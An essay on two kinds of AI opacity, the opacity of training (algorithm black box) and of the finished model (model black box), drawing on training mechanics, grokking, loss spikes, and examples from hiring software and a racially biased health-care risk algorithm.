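# Algorithm black boxes and model black boxes in large AI models: two ethical problems and how each can be governed

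## How a learning algorithm makes a model, and what "black box" can mean for each

Developers make a large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, by training it. A computer runs a learning algorithm, which processes data and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system performs some task well. When training ends, the weights stay fixed. The trained model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label.

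People often call AI systems black boxes, an engineering term for a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. The term can apply to the training process, when someone cannot find out which data went in, what the procedure rewarded, or why the weights ended up as they did. It can also apply to the finished model, when someone has the model but cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. These problems raise different ethical complaints and call for different remedies, though writers often confuse them. Roughly, the first complaint is about who answers for how the model was made, and the second is about who owes reasons to a person it affects. Telling the two problems apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

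### Training, step by step

*microgpt* (2026), a 200-line program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, shows the whole procedure. It trains a miniature language model of the same family as ChatGPT on a list of about 32,000 first names. The finished model then generates new names.

The programmer first chooses an architecture, which sets how many units, or neurons, the network has and how they connect. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that an architecture therefore defines a family of functions that share a structure but differ in their weights, and that training is a search for a good member of that family. Karpathy's network has 4,192 weights. Its first predictions are useless because the weights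 start as small random numbers.

The program then splits each name in the data into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. In this program, a token is either a single letter or a marker for the start and end of a name, which makes 27 in all. Commercial models use fragments of words and have around 100,000 different tokens. The model's task is always to assign a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. After "e", "m", "m" in the name "emma", the correct next token is "a".

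A loss function turns the quality of a prediction into a number. The usual one for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct token})$$

The loss is 0 if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. An untrained network that gives each of the 27 tokens a probability of 1/27 has a loss of about 3.3.

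Training lowers the loss by small corrections. For every weight, the program computes a slope: whether nudging this weight upward would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and the method of stepping against it is gradient descent. In essence, Stein and Raidl write the update for a single weight like this:

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

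Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is weight $i$ after $n$ steps, and $\partial L / \partial w_i$ is its slope. The program computes this slope for the current piece of data, with all the other weights at their current values. The learning rate $\epsilon$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Karpathy uses a toy formula to show how slopes are calculated. Suppose the loss is $L = a \times b + a$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, which gives $L = 8$. The slope for $a$ is $b + 1 = 4$, and the slope for $b$ is $a = 2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update rule changes $a$ to 1.96 and $b$ to 2.98, and the loss falls to about 7.80. A real network has a far longer formula, but the chain rule of calculus lets the program calculate the slope for every weight in one backward pass from the loss. This technique is called backpropagation.

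The program repeats this 1,000 times, one name per step, using a refined version of the rule that keeps running averages of past slopes. The order of the names also matters, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. The loss drops from about 3.3 to about 2.37, which means that the typical probability the model gives the correct letter rises from under 4 percent to a little over 9 percent. The program then stops changing the weights and draws letters one at a time from the model's probabilities, producing "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

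Developers of serious models also test the result on data they kept out of training. If the model does badly, they change the settings and start again.

### The stages behind a large language model

Developers of commercial chatbots use the same core procedure but add a great deal around it. K2-Horizon, a family of six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually well-documented case. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the training of the family's largest model stage by stage.

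Pretraining uses most of the computing power. The network predicts each next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and this gives it most of its knowledge and its general command of language. Mid-training continues this prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. It also extends the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

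A model that has only been through pretraining completes documents. Developers use two further methods, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to turn it into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers replace the web pages with sample conversations or demonstrations of the behavior they want and keep the rest of the procedure the same. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and the updates make high-scoring behavior more likely.

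Karpathy presents supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, but the K2 Team reversed the order for its largest model. It used reinforcement learning to turn the mid-trained version into five specialists, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. It then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and used supervised fine-tuning to close the gaps found in testing. The "learning algorithm" of a large model is therefore a pipeline, and a particular habit of the model may come from any of the stages or from the merge.

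### Code that people can read and weights that they cannot

A patient student can follow every one of Karpathy's 200 lines of code. He writes that they contain the complete method: "Everything else is just efficiency." At full scale, the K2-Horizon release includes 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data, which is probably more than one person could read. Still, each piece of the code has a stated purpose, and an engineer can check whether the code fulfills it.

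Reading the weights doesn't help in the same way. Anyone can download those of the largest K2-Horizon model, which take up 758 gigabytes and consist of about 379 billion numbers. Reading them at one per second would take some 12,000 years, but the main obstacle is that none of the numbers has a label. Training adjusted each one only by its effect on the loss, in combination with all the others. Even the tiny name generator picks up regularities, such as "q" and "u" tending to go together, but that rule isn't written anywhere in its list of 4,192 numbers.

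Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, hold that the training procedure is transparent, and point out that beginners often have to program backpropagation themselves in a first course. They consider the trained network opaque because people can inspect its weights but cannot survey them and extract the rule that leads from input to output. They compare it with the computer proof of the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a computer check 1,834 cases, far too much work for a human to retrace. Yet at any moment they could have said which case the machine was checking and what the check consisted of. If a neural network were trained for the same job, an observer might be able to name the case but generally could not say how the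 network was evaluating it.

Stein and Raidl disagree with part of this account. They agree that the learning algorithm, its settings, the data and the source code together completely describe a training run. But they deny that having this description amounts to understanding the run, because designers with full access often cannot anticipate how training will go and have to guess at good starting conditions. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Duede and Davey are discussing the procedure, while Stein and Raidl are discussing the course of the whole run. A person can follow any single step of the procedure and still not see why the run went as it did.

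### Two black boxes and two sources

An algorithm black box exists when people do not know, or cannot understand, how training produced a model. A model black box exists when people do not know, or cannot understand, why the finished model gives a particular output. Both definitions separate not knowing from not understanding because the two have different causes.

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives the standard account of those causes. It discusses spam filters, credit scoring and other systems that classify and rank people or things, and it distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. For most purposes these reduce to secrecy, where somebody withholds the information, and incomprehensibility, where the information is available but people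 do not understand it. Burrell's finer division still matters within incomprehensibility, because expert help can overcome technical illiteracy, as when a judge who cannot read code hires someone who can, but it cannot make 379 billion weights readable.

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine find much the same causes of opacity in the different parts of a system. They distinguish the training data, the "training engine" that learns from it, and the learned model. This distinction is useful because a company may publish its training code but keep its data private. They also argue that opacity depends on who is asking and for what purpose. A general description of a cancer-prediction system may be enough for a biologist who wants to use it but far too vague for a computer scientist who has to check that its training was reliable.

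Secrecy about training is common even among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 27 such releases against 24 disclosure requirements about pretraining. The average release met 5.19 of them. None gave access to its training code or enough information to replicate its data, partly because the researchers put models with substantial access to code and data into a separate group of 14. The documentation has other gaps too. It gives the amount of training data for 23 of the 27 releases, but adequately explains how the developers acquired that data for only five.

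Crossing the two black boxes with the two sources gives four situations.

| | Secrecy | Incomprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm black box:** how did training produce this model? | Developers publish a model's weights and withhold its training code and data, as with the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman checked. | A network that has long since memorized its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right ("grokking"). Researchers can have the complete record of the run and still struggle to explain it. |
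| **Model black box:** why does this model give this output? | OpenAI lets people query GPT-5.6 and keeps the weights to itself. | The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model are public, and nobody can tell by reading them why it gave a certain answer. |

The problems in the two columns, secrecy and difficulty of understanding, can occur separately. The K2 Team released its data, code and training logs, along with 380 checkpoints, which are versions of the models saved during training. Such a release removes nearly all the secrecy. The models are still hard to understand, though researchers now have the materials to work on that problem. A lender, by contrast, could score applicants with a simple five-term formula and refuse to show it to them.

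### Other names for the distinction

Philosophers who draw this distinction use different names for its two sides. Florian Boge wrote about how-opacity and what-opacity in 2022. Anders Søgaard prefers training-opacity, where experts cannot say how the training data led to the weights, and inference-opacity, where they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. He uses the pair to test which features of a network make it opaque. Stein and Raidl use the terms learning opacity and prediction opacity. Their learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it includes anything puzzling about how the weights change during training, such as how fast training converges.

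Søgaard's pair is closest to the algorithm black box and the model black box. Boge's fits less well, and readers disagree about what it means. By the definition that Stein and Raidl quote, how-opacity concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, which happens in training. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, applies the term when an observer has no insight into how a model operates, which would make it about the finished model. Boge's wording favors the first reading. His what-opacity is about what the network has learned. If physicists have a network that picks out the traces of a rare particle but don't know which physical quantity it relies on, their question is as much about the world as about the network.

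Greif explains such mismatches by distinguishing two uses of "opacity". People sometimes apply the word to the computation, meaning the steps and structures inside the machine, and sometimes to what a model represents, meaning its relation to whatever it is supposed to model. The two kinds of opacity often occur together but need not. A model with obscure inner workings can make intelligible predictions, and a scientist may learn a good deal about a model's inner workings without finding out what in the world it tracks. A promise to make an AI system "transparent" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies whether it covers the computation, what the model represents, or both.

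### What people mean by "algorithm"

In politics and the press, the word "algorithm" is ambiguous. In January 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, completed a deal that created a new American entity for the app with non-Chinese investors. According to the announcement on the website of the investment firm Silver Lake, the joint venture will "retrain, test, and update the content recommendation algorithm" on American users' data. Fortune (2026) also reported that the venture would "retrain" recommendation algorithms. Strictly speaking, engineers run a learning algorithm to retrain a model and don't retrain the learning algorithm itself, so "algorithm" here has to mean the trained recommender or the whole system around it.

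A letter from Senator Markey's office about the deal uses "algorithm" in both senses within one sentence. It says that employees of the new company would review the algorithm's source code for signs of Chinese manipulation and would retrain the recommendation algorithm. Programmers write the source code, but much of what a trained recommender ranks highly depends on its weights, which a review of the code alone would not examine. A reader who thinks both safeguards apply to the same thing will overestimate what the review covers.

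The phrase "algorithmic governance" also has two meanings. Many social scientists use it for the way algorithms order social life, which is the subject of *Algorithmic governance*, an article in the journal Internet Policy Review. *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* distinguishes governance by algorithms from governance of algorithms, in which people and institutions do the governing. Rules about black boxes belong to governance of algorithms, which includes both algorithm governance in a narrow sense and model governance. Algorithm governance in this narrow sense covers how developers make a model: the data, the objective, the training code and the records they keep. Model governance covers the finished model, through testing, explanation, access for auditors, correction and, if necessary, withdrawal. A statute with "algorithm" in its title may do either, depending on its specific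 requirements.

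## Small models that are opaque in one way but not the other

A small model can be an algorithm black box without being a model black box, or the reverse, which shows that these are separate problems with separate causes. The distinction is harder to see in large AI models because they are usually both.

### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard, who calls the two problems training-opacity and inference-opacity, wanted to know which properties of a neural network cause each of them. He starts with a model that people already consider transparent, adds one property, and checks whether they can still follow it. If they can't, that property is enough to cause opacity. He rejects the reverse experiment, removing a property from a network to see whether it becomes understandable, because a network may have several sources of opacity and could stay opaque after one is removed.

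He starts with small decision trees, which are nested if-else rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier combines one simple statistic per feature. To sort film reviews, it stores how often each word occurs in positive reviews and how often in negative ones. If "superb" appears in 300 of 10,000 positive reviews, the stored value is 0.03. When the model is small, a person can compute all these values by hand and follow every decision.

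Three of the five properties he tests turn out to be harmless on their own:

- Continuity means that a model works with smoothly varying quantities instead of yes-or-no values. Naive Bayes already does this, and a small one is still easy to follow.
- Nonlinearity means that the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs. Decision trees are nonlinear, and so is an income tax with thresholds.
- Instrumentality means that a model relies on internal variables to which nobody has given a meaning. Søgaard compares them to shorthand for a combination of inputs, as mass is shorthand for volume times density. A small tree with such a compound in one of its rules is still readable.

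Søgaard's verdict on instrumentality is the least convincing, because people already have a concept of mass but often have none for a network's internal variables. His other examples are better. Clustering methods also produce groups that match no familiar category, yet people still consider these methods transparent. He concedes that a variable combining thousands of inputs would be hard to grasp, but attributes the difficulty to size.

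A model can be inference-opaque simply because it is large. A small model's decision about a 100-word review might come down to eight positive words outweighing four negative ones. As the reviews and the vocabulary grow, too many words matter for anyone to hold in mind, and for many problems no short summary can replace the full list. A Naive Bayes model with a million parameters is therefore opaque in its decisions, but not in its training. Anyone who doubts the value for "superb" can count the reviews again and ignore the other 999,999 values.

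Incrementality can make training opaque without making the trained model opaque. An incremental algorithm learns through a series of updates, each building on the last. Søgaard finds this sufficient for training-opacity unless the order of the data is guaranteed to make no difference. ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time, has this guarantee because it arrives at the same tree whatever the order of the examples. The usual training of neural networks has no such guarantee.

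### A perceptron with two weights

The perceptron, a single artificial neuron from the 1950s, is small enough to show the effect of order in full. Suppose it has two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, and gives a case $x = (x_1, x_2)$ the score $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. A positive score means "+" and a negative score means "−". The weights start at $(0,0)$. For each training example, with its correct label $y$ written as $+1$ or $-1$, the learning algorithm applies one rule:

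$$\text{if } y\,(w \cdot x) \le 0, \quad \text{replace } w \text{ with } w + yx$$

It changes the weights only when the current score is zero or has the wrong sign. The training data are $A = (1,0)$ with label +, $B = (1,1)$ with label +, and $C = (-1,0)$ with label −.

| | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| First example | A scores 0, so $w$ becomes $(1,0)$ | B scores 0, so $w$ becomes $(1,1)$ |
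| Second example | B scores 1, no change | A scores 1, no change |
| Third example | C scores −1, no change | C scores −1, no change |
| New case $(-1,2)$ | Score −1, label − | Score +1, label + |

Both models classify all three training examples correctly, so another pass through the data would change neither model. They classify the new case differently only because one run began with A and the other with B.

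Both models are easy to understand. The first scores a case by its first number, and the second adds the two numbers. But nobody can tell from the weights alone what order the training examples came in. Someone who also has the data can work out part of it, since the two orders that begin with B lead to $(1,1)$ and the other four lead to $(1,0)$. Given $(1,0)$, that person still cannot tell whether training began with A or C. Checking every order soon becomes impractical, because 20 examples can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

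The perceptron's model is readable, but its training history can't be traced. The million-parameter Naive Bayes classifier has the opposite problem, because anyone can check its training history piece by piece but nobody can survey the whole model. If $(-1,2)$ stood for a person whom the first perceptron rejected, "your first number is negative" would explain truthfully and completely how the model reached its decision, but it would not reveal that training on the same data in a different order would have reversed that decision.

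### How small a model has to be

Søgaard goes further and proposes, as a "bold empirical hypothesis", that no small model is inference-opaque. This is hard to reconcile with *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026. One of its networks, with 432 weights, finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into explaining this accuracy but did not fully succeed. They worked out what five of the network's 16 neurons do, which is mostly to track the largest number so far while leaving out one number or another. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the researchers could not explain them in the same way. The largest network that they believe they "more-or-less" fully understand has 32 weights.

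Part of the conflict comes from different standards. Søgaard asks whether an expert can say why an input leads to an output. ARC's standard is much stricter. It requires an estimate of the network's accuracy, derived from the network's structure, that is at least as good as one obtained by testing random inputs with the same amount of computing.

Søgaard could also reply that 432 numbers are already too many to keep in mind. But if "small" just means "small enough to understand", the hypothesis can never fail. A better reply is that the number of weights is a poor measure of size. This network applies the same weights again for every number in the list, and the number of cases that a brute-force analysis has to check grows exponentially with the length of such a chain. Søgaard treats long chains of simple operations as a form of size, so his main result still holds, but the hypothesis about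 small models needs at least to be amended to include the length of these chains in its measure of size.

### Full access to a training run

The perceptron's history is opaque only because nobody recorded the order of the data. With that order, three lines of arithmetic are enough to explain it. Søgaard thinks something similar holds in principle for large networks, whose training he describes as inaccessible only without the training history.

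Stein and Raidl deny that a complete description of a run amounts to understanding it. They draw on the study of complex systems, such as the weather and animal populations, and identify three features that these systems share with neural network training.

Sensitivity to the starting point here means chiefly sensitivity to the rule for drawing the initial weights, such as how widely to spread them, and less to their exact values. In experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, two such rules led to test errors up to about 12 percentage points apart. In another experiment, a network learned its task under one rule but failed to converge under another.

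Another obstacle is feedback. The slope for each weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, and changing that weight alters their slopes, much as fox and rabbit populations affect each other. Stein and Raidl suspect that this is why nobody has a workable formula for how the individual weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers have to generalize from experiments instead, which may be biased in design or fail to replicate.

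The last is sensitivity to the data and their order. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell shapes apart, first using squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they switched. In another experiment, changing a single training image too slightly for the eye to notice reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

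Stein and Raidl's argument depends on a practical notion of understanding, in which a person understands a process if they can foresee its broad behavior without calculating it and can steer it toward a result they want. Having the full record of a run does not enable a person to do either. They conclude that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove, because a network without these three features would no longer learn in the same way.

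Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this sensitivity by making two copies of an image-recognition network, changing one slightly, and training both with the same data order and all other randomness fixed. Altering a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce different networks, with a region of higher loss on the straight path between their final weights. The same tiny changes had much less effect after the first 0.5 percent of training, and the copies did not show the exponential drift that a simple model of chaos would predict. The copies also reached similar accuracy. A developer may therefore be able to predict how accurate a network will be, but not which of many equally accurate networks training will produce. As with the two perceptrons, the difference can matter a great deal to a person whose case the networks classify differently.

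Simon, Kunin and colleagues are more hopeful in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since researchers can record every weight and every slope at every step. They agree with Stein and Raidl that the obstacle is complexity, and they admit that understanding is still "primitive". But they expect a theory of training to predict averages and overall trends, just as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. If they are right, training could become understandable at that level even if the path of each weight never does.

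### Two surprises in training

Grokking shows how much of this hope has come true. A network might learn addition modulo 10, where only the last digit counts (7 + 5 gives 2), from some of the possible sums. After memorizing those, it may do no better than chance on the rest for thousands of training steps, then abruptly get nearly all of them right.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the same delay occurs in a linear model, which is far simpler than a neural network. The simplest case they treat has more weights than training examples, and the correct answer to every input is zero. Training includes weight decay, a common addition to the update rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The random initial weights cause errors. Where these errors affect the training examples, the slope of the loss is steep enough to remove them quickly. Some combinations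 of weights, however, make no difference to any training example. For those the training loss has no slope at all, and only weight decay acts on them:

$$w^{(n+1)} = (1 - \epsilon\lambda)\, w^{(n)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. These leftovers take about 6,900 steps to halve if $\epsilon\lambda$ is 0.0001, and about 690 if it is ten times larger. While they persist, the model fits its training data but fails on new inputs. Xu and colleagues derive a minimum length for this delay from the training settings, and in their experiments small nonlinear networks responded to those settings in broadly the same way. For this kind of model, people can therefore both predict the delay and remove it, which is what Stein and Raidl's practical notion of understanding requires. Stein and Raidl's suspicion that some opacity is irreducible may still be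 correct, but a phenomenon that seems mysterious today is weak evidence for it.

The proof does not establish what happens in other networks. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews several rival accounts and finds no unified explanation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes, so a researcher who sees the same delay in a new network cannot assume that leftover weights caused it.

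Developers of large models also face loss spikes, in which a loss that has been falling suddenly jumps. *COPUS* (2026) reports that engineers saw about 20 of them while training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The Chinese company DeepSeek found two techniques that kept the training of its trillion-parameter models stable, one of which caps certain internal values at 10. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), why these techniques work "remains an open question for now". Developers can evidently control training problems without being able to explain them, and Stein and Raidl's definition somewhat conflates control with explanation.

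Even a very small model can have a loss spike during training. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one in a model with two weights, whose output is their product $w_1w_2$ and which is trained to match a single target number. The sum $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ measures how sharply the loss curves. When $\epsilon(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ exceeds 2, where $\epsilon$ is the step size, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In the paper's example, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then reach a flatter region, where the same step size is small enough for them to settle. The finished model is easy to understand because it only multiplies two numbers, but few people would have predicted the course of its training. It is still unknown whether the spikes in large training runs have this cause.

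### Replaying a run and understanding it

One objection is that good record-keeping would make this problem unimportant in practice. A developer could save the order of the data, a log of every step, and the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. Anyone could then run the training again and get the same model.

Saving the seed is not enough to replay a training run exactly. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a language-model-style network with 11,856 weights on modular arithmetic, then repeated runs with the same seed, changing only the number of processor threads. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. In 49 of 300 cases the outcome flipped between grokking and not grokking, although the overall share of runs that grokked did not detectably change. If a developer also records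 the hardware and thread count, exact replay becomes feasible, at least for a small network. How outsiders could verify such a replay is a separate problem.

But replaying a run also reproduces whatever was misleading about it. Ootani's early runs seemed to show that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking and that one of the arithmetic tasks was too hard for the network. Both conclusions were wrong. Runs with many seeds showed no such effect of the processor, and the network learned the task almost perfectly once its training data covered 40 percent of the possible inputs instead of about 8 percent.

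Understanding a training run means knowing what would have happened if something had been different. In the perceptron example, one replay shows that B came first, but it takes trying all six orders to learn that the first example alone determines the final weights. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) looked for this kind of knowledge in 360 runs of networks with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights. The tasks used one code for digits in the first position of a sum and another for digits in the second. At all three sizes, the more the two codes disagreed, the later grokking tended to start, if it happened at all. An earlier finding about weight decay did not hold even in the smallest networks when Ootani trained them from scratch. These results describe what tends to happen across many runs, but they don't explain why a particular run went one way, so someone investigating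 a single flawed model needs both the record of its training and experiments that vary that training.

Søgaard estimates that summarizing the training history of a network with $n$ weights and $m$ batches of data involves at least $m \times n^2$ interactions, which he describes as the number of updates to the weights. But if every batch changes every weight once, there are only $m \times n$ updates. The square appears only if one also counts, at each step, how every weight influenced the change in every weight. Karpathy's name generator, with 4,192 weights and 1,000 steps, has about 4.2 million updates and 17.6 billion such influences. Neither figure is a minimum, because the code, the initial weights and the ordered data are enough to regenerate the whole history.

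### Why the distinction survives

Søgaard uses a thought experiment to show that the two black boxes are distinct, even though training produces the model. Suppose one network reaches its final weights after training on a large dataset, while a second gets exactly the same weights by chance when it is randomly initialized. This is extremely unlikely but possible. The two networks produce the same outputs by the same calculations, so they are equally easy or hard to understand as models, but only the first has a training history.

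The perceptron is a more ordinary example. The weights $(1,0)$ can come from a training run that began with A or from one that began with C, or a programmer can type them in. The explanation of why the model rejected $(-1,2)$ should be the same in all three cases, but the answer to who decided on those weights, and based on what data, should depend on how they were produced.

A weaker form of the objection is correct, because knowing how a model came about can suggest where to look inside it. Stein and Raidl expect that a better grasp of training will also help to explain finished models, and researchers already try to trace individual outputs back to the training examples that influenced them. But a hypothesis based on the training history still needs testing on the model, since the same history would have led to it even if the training run had turned out differently.

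## Hiring software: who answers for the training and who owes reasons

A job applicant rejected by screening software may face both black boxes. The applicant may find that no one is accountable for how the software came to rank some people above others, and that no one will explain why it ranked their application low.

### The trainer and the screener

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish two programs in hiring software. The screener uses an applicant's characteristics to predict an outcome, such as how much that person would sell. The trainer uses data about past workers to produce the screener. The screener is therefore a trained model, and the trainer is a learning algorithm together with the choices people make when setting it up.

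They argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when software does the screening, even if nobody can read the screener. A discrimination case usually starts from a gap, for instance a lower hiring rate for women, and the court has to decide what to attribute it to. The cause may lie in the screening or outside it, as when one group had worse schools. Investigators can look for it in the ingredients of the training:

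- **The outcome.** A police department that wants "good officers" has to choose something measurable. If it chooses arrests, the screener will favor people who make many arrests over people who get on well with residents. If it chooses "people we hired in the past", the prejudices of past managers become the target.
- **The inputs.** Suppose a firm records which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there. Strong students from poor schools will then look like weak candidates, and in the United States many of them will be Black.
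- **The training data.** A firm could deliberately hire the least productive minority applicants for a while and then train a screener on their records.

An investigator who has these ingredients can also repeat the training. If the new screener predicts the chosen outcome much better than the firm's own, the firm may have trained badly on purpose. With access to the screener, the investigator can change one feature of an application and see whether the decision changes.

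All this works only if someone stores the data, the trainer and the screener and hands them over, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of a regulator and firms, some of them prejudiced. Each extra characteristic that firms are allowed to use improves their predictions but also gives the prejudiced firms another way to screen people out. If firms disclose nothing, the best rules are much like those for human managers. If they disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can let them use any characteristic that predicts the outcome, and discrimination still falls. The model assumes that groups with the same observable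 characteristics are equally productive on average, which makes the regulator's job easier than it would often be in practice.

Kleinberg and colleagues go too far when they describe the screener as more or less the "inevitable byproduct of statistical principles" once people have chosen the outcome, the inputs and the data. This is not quite right for neural networks: the two perceptrons learned from the same examples in a different order and disagreed about a new case. Such variation probably matters less for a gap between groups, which averages over many applicants, than for one person near the cutoff. The method Kleinberg and colleagues propose is good for finding out whether a company's choices put a group at a disadvantage, but less good for explaining a single rejection.

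### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best illustration comes from US health care, where health systems use commercial software to pick out patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They also had its inputs, its objective and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll the others above the 55th.

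The software did not use race as an input, but Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The disparity came from the label, the quantity that the model learned to predict. The manufacturer had chosen total medical costs in the following year. The model predicted these costs about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The scores therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to that of White patients.

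To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
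| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models' ability to find expensive or sick patients changed much less. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost brought this excess down to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent, with the same inputs and the same training process. (The study's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent Black among automatic enrollees. That figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the gap in health at the cutoff closed, and not from changing the label.)

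Finding this fault didn't require deciphering the model, which might not have helped anyway. If a patient had asked why her score was low, someone could have truthfully told her that her expected costs were low. That answer explains the output but not the mistake of treating cost as a measure of need.

### Why each black box is a moral problem

Somebody chose cost as the label, and it seems fair to ask who. In 2022, the philosopher Trystan Goetze explained why such questions are hard to answer. Designers are far from the eventual harm, each member of a large team plays only a small part in it, and nobody can fully predict what the system will do in use. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

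Good records would close part of that gap. They could show who proposed predicting cost, who approved it, and whether anyone compared cost with illness. But sometimes every choice looked reasonable when people made it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that predicting cost was standard across the industry, including among nonprofit hospitals and government agencies. For such cases, Goetze proposes that developers are "morally entangled" with what they build and should take responsibility for its harms even when they are not to blame. A dog owner who pays for a bite that nobody could have foreseen accepts a similar responsibility. Secrecy is still an obstacle, because an injured person first has to find out who the developers were.

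The complaint about reasons concerns the person affected by the decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh derives a right to explanation from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to know an institution's rules so they can plan around them, and how it applied those rules so they can contest mistakes. Bram Vaassen argues that opaque systems that make life-changing decisions undermine autonomy, because they prevent people from shaping their lives by acting on causes they understand.

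Suppose hiring software marks down an applicant because she spent two years out of work. If she knows this, she can explain the gap in her next application, or object that she was on parental leave. Otherwise, she may spend a year retraining for no purpose. A complete account of how the software was trained would not help her much. The employer made the decision, so it can't refuse to give her a reason on the grounds that someone else built the software. Whether the law requires an employer to explain its decision is a separate question.

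One worry about giving reasons is that applicants will use them to game the model. This is a problem if the model relies on something superficial, such as a keyword. But if it relies on a genuine qualification, applicants who respond by acquiring it are doing what the employer wants.

### Human recruiters are opaque too

A common reply to both complaints is that people are black boxes too. Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument in detail and describe an experiment in which researchers sent out fictitious resumes that were identical except for the names. Resumes with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. The experiment showed that employers in general discriminated, but it could not prove that any particular employer did. Asking them might not have helped, because people often invent reasons for their choices afterward and believe them. A manager also can't reliably say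 what she would have done if the applicant had been a man, whereas an investigator can change the applicant's sex in the software's input and see whether the result changes.

This does little to weaken the complaint about responsibility. A manager may not know why she preferred one candidate, but she made the choice and her employer answers for it. With software, engineers, data suppliers, a vendor and a client all share in the choice. Software with full training records does have one advantage over a manager, since no court can reconstruct the experiences that formed her prejudices. Software without those records lacks both a traceable history and an obvious person to hold responsible.

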